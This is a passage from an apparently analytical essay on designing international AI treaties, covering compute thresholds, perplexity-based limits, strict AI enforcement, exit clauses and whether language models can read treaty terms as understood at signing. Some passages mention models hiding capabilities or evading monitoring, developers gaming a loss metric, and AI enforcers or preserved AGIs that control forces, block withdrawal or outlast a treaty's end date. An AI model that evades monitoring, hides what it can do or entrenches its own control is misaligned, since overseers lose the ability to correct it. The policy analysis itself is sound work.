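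Under the specific wording, the lawyers restricted the ordinary satellite but mostly allowed the strange one. Canfil reports an effect of almost five points on a seven-point scale. Under the general wording, they tended to restrict both. Which client they advised made little difference, although those advising the government wrote more about its credibility and less about the plain meaning of the text.

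The result about clients is the most interesting, since one might expect lawyers to reach whatever conclusion their government wants. The result about wording is less surprising, because Canfil wrote the specific version so that it arguably excluded the strange orbit. The writers also knew that judges would score them on persuasiveness, and no real satellite depended on their answers.

The history of the Geneva Protocol also fits the thesis less well than Canfil suggests. In December 1969 the UN General Assembly declared, by 80 votes to 3, that the protocol's rule covered all chemical agents of warfare, but 36 states abstained. Ford's order renounced only the first use of tear gas, with exceptions such as rescue missions, and his government still maintained that the protocol did not cover tear gas. The broad wording helped change US conduct but didn't produce agreement on its meaning. States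 largely settled the matter in 1993, when they agreed in the detailed Chemical Weapons Convention not to use riot control agents "as a method of warfare".

The word "activities" in the International Labour Organization's convention on freedom of association is a harder case for the thesis. The word is very general, and a strike is plainly an activity. Yet employers and workers argued for more than thirty years over whether the convention protected strikes, and four of the fourteen judges still disagreed with the court's answer. Canfil could reply that strikes are not a new technology and that the convention grants a freedom rather than imposing a ban. Both points are true, but they narrow the thesis to bans on new devices. General wording seems to settle whether a thing belongs to a category, but it seems to help less when states disagree about whether they ever accepted the obligation.

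In the specimen clause, "10^26" is specific, "peaceful" is vague and "scientific purposes" is general. Because "scientific purposes" is part of an exception, its generality should widen what the clause permits. A kind of science that nobody imagined at signing is still science, so the exception would cover it if it was peaceful.

### How a limit on training operations ages

A limit like 10^26 operations is a proxy for a model's capabilities, which the parties care about but find harder to measure. As methods improve, the same number of operations produces a more capable model, even though the meaning of "10^26" hasn't changed. Evolutive interpretation can't correct for this, because a number has no newer meaning for an interpreter to adopt.

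Reaching a given ability takes fewer operations over time, mainly because developers improve their algorithms with more efficient designs and cleaner data. If the number of operations needed falls by a factor of r each year, an ability that took 10^26 operations when the treaty was signed takes 10^26 / r^t after t years. If r is 3, it takes 10^26 / 81, or about 1.2 × 10^24, after four years.

| Yearly fall in operations needed | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 4 years |
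|---|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 5.0 × 10^25 | 2.5 × 10^25 | 6.3 × 10^24 |
| Threefold | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 1.2 × 10^24 |
| Fivefold | 2.0 × 10^25 | 4.0 × 10^24 | 1.6 × 10^23 |
| Tenfold | 1.0 × 10^25 | 1.0 × 10^24 | 1.0 × 10^22 |

The threefold rate is close to what the research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 for language models released up to 2023, and progress has probably sped up since then. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) found that the prediction error of OpenAI's models has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. That figure can't replace the threefold rate, because error also falls when a company uses more computation, but it is a reason to take the lower rows of the table seriously.

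Computation after training is another cause. A trained model can produce much better results by writing out longer reasoning, or by making many attempts and keeping the best. The specimen clause does not count this computation because it is not training.

Developers can also use distillation, which means training a small model to imitate the answers of a large one. The small model's training may use far fewer than 10^26 operations even if the large model's did not. The clause doesn't specify whether to add the two models' operations together. If the large model already existed when the treaty came into force, or belongs to a state that hasn't joined the treaty, there may be no breach.

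An outdated limit can be under-inclusive, missing conduct that the parties meant to stop. Suppose a weapons-design model needed 2 × 10^26 operations at signing. Four years later, at the threefold rate, a laboratory could build an equally capable one with about 2.5 × 10^24, far below the limit. An outdated limit can also be over-inclusive, catching conduct that nobody wanted to stop, such as a large commercial run for a model that translates film subtitles. The specimen clause could easily have both faults at once, since its number measures the computation used to build a model rather than the danger the model poses.

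### A treaty with adjustable numbers

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, has published *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*. The treaty would ban any training run above 10^24 operations, and any run above 10^23 that further trains an existing model. States would have to report runs between 10^22 and 10^24 in advance, and runs below 10^22 would need no approval. MIRI presents these thresholds as guesses.

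To keep its thresholds from becoming outdated, the draft would let the head of a new international agency change them immediately if waiting posed a security risk. The change would lapse after thirty days unless the agency's fifteen-member council approved it. The council would seek consensus for 24 hours and then vote. Ten members make a quorum, so six votes could be enough. But a single party's objection would block an amendment to the treaty's articles. The agency could also test models trained within the limits to see whether the limits were still low enough.

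The speed makes sense because the review conferences that the draft also provides for would meet only every three years. At a threefold annual rate, a limit would be 27 times too loose by the time the first one met. But such speed would also let a few officials redefine overnight what every party had promised. Governments deleted an article on modification by practice from the Vienna Convention because it bypassed their parliaments, and they might not accept this either.

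MIRI's draft also tries to slow the ageing itself by restricting research that would make AI development more efficient. Parties could not fund, teach or publish work that the agency banned. If this succeeded, r would fall towards 1 and the number would stay effective for much longer. It is the most direct remedy on offer and also the most intrusive. Inspectors can count chips far more easily than they can detect research, so the agency might have to interview researchers and track where they work.

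The draft also addresses over-inclusion by letting two-thirds of the council authorise larger runs for purposes such as medical technology. Unlike the specimen clause, it defines how to count operations, using the higher of the raw total and the equivalent in a standard 16-bit format. Like the Chemical Weapons Convention, the draft combines its numbers with a general ban, in this case on developing superintelligence "by any means".

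### Measuring the model instead

Fixed terms could age less if they were based on measurements of the trained model instead of the computation used to train it. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers agree on common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross them until they can understand and monitor their models better. Perplexity is a score for how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. If a model gives each word that actually comes next a probability of one half, its perplexity is 2, and if it gives a quarter, its perplexity is 4. Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, called loss, and measure it after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a large body of text. Pachocki (2026) argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that pretraining is the underlying process from which modern AI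 gets its intelligence.

On 30 November, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman made this idea part of a wider proposal to limit how capable superintelligence becomes "relative to people". Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. Altman and Brockman don't say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that crossed it. Their plan is for companies, but a treaty could use the same measure.

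A perplexity limit would stay useful longer than a limit on operations, because the score reflects improvements in pretraining algorithms. But it doesn't reflect anything done after pretraining. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, OpenAI's scores hardly changed between GPT-4 in 2023 and GPT-5.2 in late 2025, so nearly all the company's progress in that period came from later stages. A limit set just below GPT-4's score in 2023 would have stopped very little of that progress.

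Ivanov estimates this in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, which compares 19 downloadable models released between January 2025 and July 2026. Among models with the same perplexity, scores on a general index of ability rose by 6.9 points a year, against 13.3 points for the best downloadable models overall. If this held elsewhere, a perplexity cap could at most halve the speed of progress, with a plausible range from about a third to three quarters of the current speed. Ivanov doubts that the figure would apply directly to the leading companies, especially under a cap, because they would then put all their effort into the stages the cap doesn't cover.

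Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, replied on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit, including that it does not capture gains from reinforcement learning, a later stage in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, cites the example of two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 for ability. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on the reply, GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored only 137, so the limit would have stopped the weaker model first.

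Kaplan also thinks the measure is easy to game. A company could adjust its training so that the loss looks worse while the model stays just as capable, and lose almost nothing by doing so. Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z. However capable the model is, its perplexity on ordinary text is infinite because it assigns zero probability to a letter that occurs there. Even without gaming, scores may not be comparable. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models split text into more pieces per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their perplexity per piece. Ivanov corrected for this in his own comparison, so it looks fixable. Gaming is more serious because, as in the novichok problem, a determined party can see from a published test exactly what to design around.

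The third drawback is that a cap on pretraining would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce models that depart from what people intend. He would also track the ability of finished models, their capacity to evade monitoring and how much they speed up AI research. These are closer to what the parties to a treaty would care about, but they are harder to measure, and a model might hide them. A treaty that used them would therefore lose some of the certainty that makes a numerical limit attractive for AI enforcement.

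### Outdated terms under strict enforcement

People usually enforce outdated rules less strictly. Police ignore old offences, inspectors concentrate on serious cases, and governments quietly stop complaining about violations. A strict AI enforcer would do none of this unless it was designed to. No treaty has tried such enforcement, so its drawbacks can only be inferred.

Suppose that eight years after signing, laboratories plan 500 commercial runs a year that exceed 10^26 operations but worry nobody. Human inspectors with time for twenty investigations would probably skip nearly all of them. AI enforcers in every laboratory would refuse all 500 until the parties amended the clause. An over-inclusive term therefore does more harm under strict enforcement, because the enforcers apply it to every run it wrongly covers.

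Under-inclusion becomes more harmful for a different reason. A human inspector who found the weapons-design model trained with 2.5 × 10^24 operations might have to admit that the clause allowed it, but she could still warn her government, and other parties could protest that the run defeated the treaty's purpose. An enforcer that only compared the count with 10^26 would approve the run, and the laboratory could then cite that approval as proof of good behaviour. It could also plan future runs to stop just short of the limit, knowing the enforcer would approve those too.

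Strict enforcement has some advantages over lenient enforcement, which can keep a bad rule on the books for decades and lets officials choose whom to spare, a kind of discretion that rival states distrust. If a machine refused 500 harmless runs, governments would have a strong reason to fix the clause. But this pressure arises only when a clause is too broad, because laboratories complain when their runs are blocked and have no reason to complain when the enforcer allows something it should have stopped. Under strict enforcement, the parties would probably hear within days that a clause was too broad, but the gaps in a clause that was too narrow could grow for years before anyone noticed.

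## Would states sign a treaty whose meaning can change, or one whose meaning cannot?

A government that expects AI to enforce a treaty strictly has more reason than usual to ask, before signing, what the words will require in ten years. It may end up bound by something it never agreed to if their meaning can change, or stuck with a clause that no longer serves its purpose if their meaning is fixed.

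### The case for fixed meaning

The oldest argument for fixed meaning is that a treaty binds a state because the state consented to it, and a government can consent only to what it understands at the time. Consent matters even more when AI agents enforce the treaty. *Treaty-Following AI* defends treaties as a legitimate standard for these agents partly because governments have negotiated and accepted them, whereas nobody outside a company has accepted its code of conduct. Treaties lose much of that advantage if the agents later apply a meaning that no government has accepted.

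Defenders of evolutive interpretation reply that a state can consent to a process as well as to a rule. For example, a state that accepts a court's jurisdiction doesn't know how the court will decide. They are right, but their argument works only if the state knew it was accepting a process.

A more practical concern is that states rely on a treaty's current meaning. Suppose a state closes its weapons-design programme because the specimen clause stops its rival from running one. Its engineers find other work, and it can't rebuild the programme quickly if a new reading of "peaceful" later frees the rival. Fixed meaning protects the state from that change, but not from a rival that learns to train the same model with fewer operations than the clause's limit.

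Fixed meaning also seems fairer to the parties. Each made concessions in exchange for what it received, and a new reading changes the terms afterward, which is why Judge Skotnikov doubted that Nicaragua would have accepted an expanding right over its own river. But a bargain can become unequal even if its meaning stays fixed. A limit of 10^26 operations might burden two states equally at signing but only one of them later, if the other's companies learn to do without large training runs.

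Of the arguments for fixed meaning, the one about capture holds up best. Whoever controls the interpreter can use a new reading to get what they could not get in negotiations. Maas and Olasunkanmi note that states behind in AI may fear that a leading state will go back on its promises as the gap grows. The leading state might also supply the models that read the treaty. Fixed meaning gives it less room to change the treaty in its favor, because a powerful state can help create current usage but cannot add to the evidence of how people used a word in the year of signing. People can still slant history, as the quarrel over the 1948 drafting records on strikes suggests, but the other side can check a slanted account against records it also holds.

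### The case for letting meaning change

States sign treaties to achieve something. If "peaceful" at signing covered a kind of research that later turns out to start wars, an enforcer that keeps the old meaning defeats the purpose of the clause. But the parties may not share a purpose. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, points out that states might agree to limit AI for different reasons, including human extinction, military instability, engineered pandemics and unemployment. An enforcer that updated the meaning to serve the treaty's purpose would have to choose among them.

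The case for letting a treaty's meaning change is stronger when the treaty is meant to last, because negotiators can foresee the next five years better than the next century. States could sign for only five years, but some treaties are very hard to renegotiate. Mayer (2020), in *Treaty Interpretation Under a Covenant Paradigm*, calls these "momentous" treaties, with nuclear non-proliferation as the main example. Their collapse could be disastrous, and no overlapping agreement would take over if they failed. An investment treaty usually has none of these problems, so Mayer accepts reading it like a contract.

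Mayer proposes reading momentous treaties like the covenants of the Hebrew Bible and the ancient Near East. The parties to a covenant treated each other as kin, and their obligations could grow over time. An interpreter would start from the text but also draw on the parties' shared history and values. A covenant could last indefinitely, and a breach by one side would not normally release the other.

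The difficulty of renegotiating a treaty is an argument for letting its meaning evolve, especially if every party must approve an amendment, because a single objector can then keep a bad clause in force. But a unanimity rule also makes a bad interpretation hard to reverse. If the enforcer misreads "peaceful" and one party benefits from the mistake, that party can block the correction. Rival governments are also unlikely to think of each other as kin, and Mayer's covenant would require them to accept growing obligations with no way out.

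A last argument is that the parties chose open words on purpose. In *Flexibility provisions in the design of international law* (2016), the political scientist Barbara Koremenos argues that vague language is a deliberate, rational choice. This weakens the idea that negotiators would have defined every open word if they had had more time. But it doesn't show why the parties wanted open words. They may have wanted the meaning to develop, or each may have hoped that its own reading would win, in which case they never agreed that anyone could update the word.

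### An illustration with numbers

The following figures are invented. States A and B are considering a permanent AI treaty, and each gets 0 if they don't sign. If the meaning stays the same, each gains 10. If it drifts in A's favour, A gains 40 and B loses 20, and if it drifts against A, those results are reversed. Let p be the probability of drift and q the probability that any drift goes against A. Then:

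A's expected gain = 10 + 30p(1 − 2q)

| Chance of drift (p) | Chance that it goes against A (q) | A's expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | 10 |
| 50% | 50% | 10 |
| 50% | 75% | 2.5 |
| 20% | 90% | 5.2 |
| 50% | 90% | −2 |

If drift is equally likely to help or hurt A, its probability makes no difference to the average. A cautious government might still refuse, because losing 20 would bother it more than gaining the extra 30 would please it. If A expects drift to go against it, the probability matters a lot.

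If B also thinks drift will probably hurt A, B expects to gain 22 and can offer A a concession worth more than 2. Mutual suspicion is worse. If each government sees a 50% chance of drift and a 90% chance that drift would hurt it, each expects to lose 2 by signing. Neither signs, although a stable treaty would have been worth 10 to each.

Promising a fixed meaning won't necessarily make the treaty worth signing. Suppose the words can't change, but there is a 60% chance that new technology will make them useless, leaving A with no protection and a loss of 10. If A gains 10 otherwise, its expected gain is 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 10, which is again −2.

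### What states write into their treaties

Research on treaty design shows how governments handle this kind of risk. Koremenos (2019), in *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment*, describes a random sample of 234 agreements from the UN's treaty collection, dating from 1925 to 2004 and covering economics, the environment, human rights and security. One team of coders recorded the problems that states faced, and another recorded the terms that states chose. About 60% of the agreements involved high uncertainty about the future, meaning that events could substantially change who gained or that nobody could be sure how the agreement would work in practice.

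The figures below come from this sample, as reported in the opening chapter of Koremenos's *The Continent of International Law* (2016) and in its chapter *Escape clauses and withdrawal clauses*. An escape clause lets a party temporarily suspend an obligation without breaking the treaty, while a withdrawal clause lets it leave the treaty.

| Feature | Share of agreements |
|---|---|
| Withdrawal clause | 70% |
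| Escape clause | 19% |
| End date (economic agreements) | Over 80% |
| End date (environmental agreements) | Just over half |
| No withdrawal clause, escape clause or end date | About 6% (13 agreements) |

States rarely sign treaties that are both permanent and impossible to leave. In *Contracting around International Uncertainty*, Koremenos (2005) found that states give treaties end dates more often when the future is less certain and when they are more averse to risk. They seem to tolerate a good deal of uncertainty as long as they can limit how long a treaty binds them.

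The 1962 International Coffee Agreement gave each exporting country a quota, which also determined its votes. Brazil and Colombia wanted quotas that would preserve their dominance, while African growers, whose production was rising fast, wanted quotas that could change. The two sides probably could not have agreed on permanent quotas. Because the agreement was temporary, each side could accept its quota for a few years and then bargain again. The states changed the quotas in 1968, 1976 and 1983, and Brazil's share fell from 39.2% in the first agreement to 30.8% in the 1983 one.

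The terms were definite while they lasted, and the parties changed them themselves, so nobody had to reinterpret "quota" to achieve this. Koremenos argues that a short commitment like this can be more serious than a permanent one, since states may sign a permanent treaty because it is vague and requires little of them.

The sample is limited evidence about interpretation because the figures don't show which agreements had fixed meanings, and a court can read even a five-year treaty evolutively. The figures also cover only agreements that states concluded, so they can't show which terms caused other negotiations to fail. Still, an AI treaty would involve more uncertainty than one on coffee, and the pattern suggests that governments would ask for an end date before they asked for a rule on how to interpret the treaty.

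### Why a way out can hold a treaty together

*The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions* (Rosendorff and Milner, 2001) shows that an escape clause can make cooperation last longer. In its model, two identical countries have agreed to keep trade barriers low, but political pressure for protection changes unpredictably in both countries from one period to the next. Without an escape clause, a government under pressure can either keep its promise or cheat and end the agreement. With one, it can also raise barriers for one period, accept a penalty and then return to cooperation.

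Governments choose a moderate penalty for using the clause before the agreement starts. If the penalty is too low, they use the clause constantly and the agreement achieves little. A penalty above a certain threshold makes the agreement rigid and therefore unstable, because governments never use the clause, and sooner or later a shock is severe enough that one of them cheats and cooperation ends.

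Trade practice fits the claim that governments use a measure less when it is more burdensome. Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, governments invoked the formal escape clause, which exposed them to demands for compensation, 150 times between 1950 and 1994. They used less burdensome anti-dumping measures over two thousand times from 1970 to about the end of the century.

Rosendorff and Milner also discuss the political scientist James Fearon's point that states bargain harder over a deal the longer it will last, because they will have to live with the result. Making an agreement easier to enforce can therefore make it harder to reach. An escape clause reduces the stakes. By the same logic, a treaty that machines would enforce perfectly and forever could be the hardest to negotiate.

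Flexibility looks less useful in other models. *International Agreements, Economic Sovereignty and Exit* finds that when a country might leave, the best initial level of cooperation is lower. In *Endogenous Politics and the Design of Trade Institutions*, Buzard treats political pressure as created by lobbies. If lobbies can use an escape clause to win favours, the clause no longer gives governments flexibility when they really need it. Buzard suggests that this may be why the World Trade Organization ties its safeguards to measurable economic indicators.

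These models don't address interpretation, but their logic about escape clauses can be applied to it. A state that can stretch the meaning of "peaceful" whenever it likes has an escape clause with no penalty. It doesn't have to announce that it is using the clause or return to the old rule afterwards. Rosendorff and Milner's reasoning suggests that it would use this freedom far too often. A fixed term with a public escape clause that carries a penalty would be safer.

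Escape clauses work less well for AI than for trade. When a government lifts a temporary tariff, trade can resume, but a model trained during a one-month suspension of an AI treaty still exists afterward. Rosendorff and Milner observe that arms control treaties often lack escape clauses, and suggest that domestic pressure is less of a problem there. Companies would put a lot of pressure on their governments over an AI treaty, so governments might want an escape clause, as they do in trade, but their rivals would have the same reasons to refuse one as in arms control.

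### Leaving instead of reinterpreting

If the parties can't reinterpret or suspend a clause, they can still leave the treaty. Finke examined the exit terms of arms control and environmental treaties to see what an agreement limiting frontier AI might borrow. None of the treaties specified conditions for ending the whole agreement once it had achieved its purpose. Their exit terms mostly dealt with individual states that wanted to leave early.

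Many arms treaties let a state withdraw if "extraordinary events" have endangered its supreme interests. The United States used such a clause in 2002 to leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, citing possible attacks by terrorists and rogue states. North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but many other parties don't recognise the withdrawal, and some, including the United States, treat North Korea as still bound.

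A state has few ways to leave a treaty that has no exit clause. Under Article 56 of the Vienna Convention, the default is that it can't leave unless the parties intended to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw. Article 62 permits withdrawal after a fundamental change of circumstances, but only if the old circumstances were an essential basis of the parties' consent and the change radically transforms what they still have to do. Finke thinks Article 62 might apply to an AI agreement if a state outside it gained a realistic chance of overtaking the members.

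Finke recommends a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limit on computing power, covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and damage to society. If the parties couldn't agree on the conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. A state could withdraw after extraordinary events with four months' notice, about as long as the fastest construction of a frontier data centre has taken. This is meant to let members leave in time to stay ahead of an outsider that started building. Four months is fairly short, at the 28th percentile of notice periods in 86 agreements that Koremenos and a co-author analysed.

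Withdrawal has an advantage over reinterpretation because everyone can see it. A government announces a date and gives a reason, and the others can respond. But a state that objects only to the reading of "peaceful" must also give up the limit on operations, and if only two powers signed, its withdrawal ends the treaty. If the treaty has an expiry date, developers who expect it to lapse can use the last year to prepare for a rush. Finke would omit the withdrawal clause if no outsider could realistically build frontier AI.

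The earlier illustration shows why a right to exit can still be worth including. Suppose either state can leave when drift goes against it, losing 5, and the other then gets 0. The two suspicious governments, each expecting a 50% chance of drift and a 90% chance of being the loser if it happens, expect to gain 2.75 instead of losing 2. Both therefore sign, though they expect to gain much less than the 10 that a stable treaty would have given them.

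### When the enforcer also guards the exit

Finke assumes that no party can physically stop another from breaking the agreement, and that great powers therefore comply mainly to protect their reputations. An AI enforcer might make the first assumption false. If it ran in a state's laboratories and ministries, it could refuse to prepare for withdrawal, or to start a prohibited run before the notice period ended. Nobody has tried this, so its effects can only be inferred.

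According to *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement* (2020), exit clauses should encourage states to join because they insure a state against changed circumstances, and a long notice period protects it from others leaving suddenly to gain an advantage. An AI enforcer would make the notice period harder to cheat, since a rival could not spend a four-month notice period secretly training the model it was leaving the treaty to build.

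The same strictness could undermine the insurance that the exit clause provides. In the illustration, if leaving means losing c, each suspicious government expects to gain 5 − 0.45c from signing, so it will sign only if c is less than about 11. If the enforcer raises c above that, the exit clause is still in the text but no longer gives any government a reason to join.

The exit clause also needs interpretation, because somebody has to decide whether events are "extraordinary". The withdrawing government now makes that judgement itself, and other states can protest, as they did with North Korea. If the AI enforcer decided instead, it could stop a state from leaving by ruling that the state's reasons were not extraordinary. If the meaning of "extraordinary" could also change over time, a state might lose its ability to withdraw without any vote.

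The argument for fixed meaning is stronger for exit terms than for anything else in the treaty. A state can accept more uncertainty about what "peaceful" means if it is certain that it can leave. The safest clause would probably let the withdrawing government judge its own reasons and have the enforcer check only that it gave notice and that the notice period had passed.

### Could a treaty lock in a mistake?

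A more speculative worry is that a treaty could last so long that nobody is ever able to correct it. In *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do nearly all the mental work people can, could keep an institution's aims stable for extremely long periods. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) describes how a dominant power could use AGI this way. It would train an AGI to understand a constitution and want to enforce it. It would then give the AGI control over the police and armed forces, or ensure that the AI systems running them obey the constitution. It would also store copies of the AGI in many places so that no accident could destroy them all.

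The last step is the most relevant to interpretation. AI systems may change as they learn, so the power periodically reloads the original AGI to check whether the later ones still follow the constitution. Forethought compares this to asking the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton, instead of the Supreme Court, what the American constitution means.

Written texts have helped institutions survive because people can copy them unchanged. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives constitutions and scriptures as examples. But the original readers died, and their successors understood the words differently. Storing the AI that interprets a treaty would remove that source of change. Courts that look for fixed meaning have to reconstruct how people once understood a word, whereas a treaty's parties could consult the original interpreter.

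Forethought thinks two countries could bind themselves in the same way if each could verify that the other's military and law-enforcement AI was aligned with the treaty. It considers this possible in principle, given future advances in understanding how AI models work internally. It also thinks some such treaties, though not necessarily permanent ones, would be desirable because they could prevent wars. Maas and Olasunkanmi mean something milder when they write that treaty-following agents might make promises "nearly irrevocable".

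Fixing a treaty's meaning could lock in errors. If the negotiators misjudged which research was dangerous, a preserved interpreter would repeat their mistake. It would also have to answer questions they never considered, and it might give those answers with the same authority as its others.

Evolving meaning isn't a reliable protection, because a process of change can settle on a bad result. *Interactive Alignment* (2026) models an economy of AI agents whose constitutions are simple rules for trading and sharing resources, and these rules can mutate. Agents with a simple altruistic rule soon lose out to selfish mutants that give people less. The model is highly simplified and doesn't involve treaties, but it shows that the variants that spread need not be ones anybody would choose. An enforcer's reading of "peaceful" could likewise drift towards whatever causes the fewest complaints from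 powerful users. A preserved interpreter could even protect this kind of drift, if its original instruction was to keep updating the meanings of words by a flawed method.

Combining the two approaches could be worse than either if the substantive terms evolve while the exit terms are fixed and very strict. A state would then face obligations it never accepted and have no way to leave.

Lock-in of this kind requires that the enforcer control enough force, or enough essential machinery, that governments can't switch it off, and that its builders be able to verify that it will keep its aims. A system that only blocks training runs in a few laboratories doesn't meet those conditions, but governments could gradually move toward them by letting the enforcer guard its own updates or by giving it control of weapons as well as laboratories. An end date limits the damage from either kind of error only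 if the enforcer stops on that date and can't interpret the clause as permission to continue.

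## Can a language model apply a term as it was understood at signing?

Saving a copy of the AI system first used to interpret a treaty may not keep the treaty's meaning fixed. The copy's internal settings would never change, but its interpretations still could, and they might not match the meaning at signing even on the first day.

A language model is trained on text from many dates. A model finished in 2027 would have learned "peaceful" from Cold War treaties, old novels and recent news, and that mix of meanings may not match what governments signing a treaty that year meant by the word.

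The model's answer also depends on the system it runs in. Osmond and Jego point to an agent's standing instructions, its access permissions and the code that runs the model in a loop. An operator who changed "apply the treaty" to "apply the treaty cautiously" could narrow the meaning of "peaceful" without altering the model.

A frozen model must also classify things that did not exist when its training ended. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which describes a set of models trained on Polish text from before 1918, summarises earlier research showing that models do worse on text from after their training period. According to that research, larger models don't solve the problem, and further training on newer text recovers only part of the loss. Further training could also change how the model interprets the old term, which freezing was meant to prevent.

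### How consistent are models' readings?

Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting from the bench*, tested whether models give consistent answers about the ordinary meaning of legal words. They gave 15 models 138 short insurance disputes, such as whether a navigation device is a car "accessory", and worded each question nine ways. Some wordings swapped "yes or no" for "no or yes", and others added a negation or asked whether the model agreed with a statement. The facts and the policy stayed the same, so a consistent reader would reach the same conclusion all nine times. The models did so in only 9 of the 2,070 model-dispute pairs.

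The figure makes the better models look worse than they were. Many of the 15 models were small, and one wording was a double negative that people also find hard. GPT-4 gave the same answer to every wording on only five of the 138 disputes, but on 125 it reached the same conclusion for at least seven wordings. Still, someone could often get the answer they wanted by choosing the wording, which Purushothama and colleagues call "prompt shopping".

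More than 1,300 Americans had judged the same disputes, and GPT-4 came closest of the models to their answers. Its answers to the plainest wording explained 60% of the variation in how many people thought a loss was covered. It matched the majority 83% of the time when the cutoff between "yes" and "no" was chosen afterward to fit the human answers. Always answering "covered" would have matched the majority 61% of the time. These questions were about present-day English, which should be easier for a model than the usage of a past year.

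*LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (2025) reports a simpler test, in which three models answered each of 500 legal questions repeatedly. The models contradicted themselves on 10.6%, 43.0% and 50.4% of the questions. All three were unstable on 24 questions, about twice the 11.5 expected if each model's instability were independent of the others'. A legal expert then reviewed pairs of answers in which the same model had ruled for opposite sides, and found no unsound analysis. Perhaps good lawyers would also disagree on these questions. But the result suggests that it would be hard to catch an AI enforcer's mistakes by reading its reasons.

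Tests on treaties are few and small. In a January 2026 talk in the American Society of International Law's *ILTechIG New Developments & New Voices Series*, Jack Nelson used the real example of a spacecraft that crashed on the Moon carrying tardigrades, microscopic animals that can survive extreme conditions. The question was whether they were "harmful contamination" under the Outer Space Treaty. ChatGPT gave a competent but unremarkable analysis when asked to answer as an international lawyer. Its analysis became much more persuasive when the prompt described a game in which the Vienna Convention's principles were cards to play before an audience of judges. This is a single case, and the more persuasive analysis may not have been more accurate.

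Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, gave GPT-4o a simulated appeal in an international war crimes case. They varied how sympathetic the defendant seemed and whether the lower court had followed precedent, as an earlier experiment with 31 US federal judges had done. Sympathy influenced the judges, but GPT-4o responded strongly to precedent and not to sympathy, and prompts designed to make it behave more like the judges failed. Rival governments might welcome an enforcer that sympathy doesn't sway, though following precedent is a different skill from recovering what a word once meant. A model that defers to precedent would follow the San Juan judgment, which let the meaning of "commerce" evolve, as readily as the Morocco judgment, which gave "disputes" its meaning at signing.

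Developers have since replaced most of the models in these experiments. Current models are far more capable and probably more consistent, though results from GPT-4's generation can't show how large the improvement is.

### When a new model reads the old text

*Treaty-Following AI* treats the treaty as a "stable, and certified referent text" for the agents that obey it. The reading of a text can change while its wording stays the same, as happened with a Florida prenuptial agreement that law professors Yonathan Arbel and David Hoffman used to show how models might help courts. Millions of dollars depended on the length of the marriage, which the agreement measured up to the filing for divorce. The wife had filed, withdrawn, and filed again years later. When asked which filing counted, an OpenAI model gave the word "second" a probability of 94.72% and "first" 0.68%.

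OpenAI later retired that model. Its recommended replacement rated "first" more than twice as likely as "second" when given the same agreement and question. When the blank appeared in a slightly different sentence, about "the date of" the filing, the replacement rated "second" five times as likely as "first".

A software update could cause drift in how an AI enforcer applies a treaty term, even though the treaty had not been amended. For example, the defence ministry's enforcer might approve a vaccine production run in March and refuse an identical one in April after an update.

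Before switching models, the parties could run the old and new ones on the same test cases. If the two agree on 990 of 1,000 cases, and the tests resemble real work, then agents that make 100,000 treaty decisions a year will decide about 1,000 of them differently after the switch. Even where the models agree, both may have the original meaning wrong, because both may have learned the same later usage.

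### Asking a modern model about the past

The cheapest method is to ask a current model what a term meant in a given year. Deeks and Hollis (2025), in *Large Language Models and International Law*, tried this informally with the Warsaw Convention of 1929, which makes airlines liable for certain injuries caused by an "accident". They asked ChatGPT whether the word covered a flight attendant's failure to act that led to a passenger's death. It answered no for ordinary people in 2003, no for the states that were parties in 2003, and no for what the parties had intended in 1929. (The US Supreme Court had held in 2004 that an airline's refusal to help a sick passenger could be an accident.)

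The three matching answers may mean that the word's meaning hadn't changed, or that the model gave its usual answer and adjusted only the explanation. The answers alone don't show which. There is reason to suspect the second, because *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025) reports no evidence that simply prompting leading models to write as people of an earlier time produces convincing results.

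### Retrieval from a dated archive

A better method is retrieval, in which the model works from supplied documents instead of what it learned in training. The documents are the treaty in every authentic language, its preparatory work, other treaties of the period and samples of how people used the term at the time, all labelled by date. A search program removes anything later than the signing, finds the passages that bear on the term and passes them to the model with the question. The model then proposes a definition, with the supporting passages attached so that lawyers from each side can check it.

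The amount of text is manageable. Deeks and Hollis note that Google's NotebookLM accepted 50 files of up to 500,000 words each. That total of 25 million words is probably more than the full record of most negotiations. Because Article 32 of the Vienna Convention lets preparatory work determine a meaning only in limited circumstances, the model should first produce a reading without that material and then a second reading with it.

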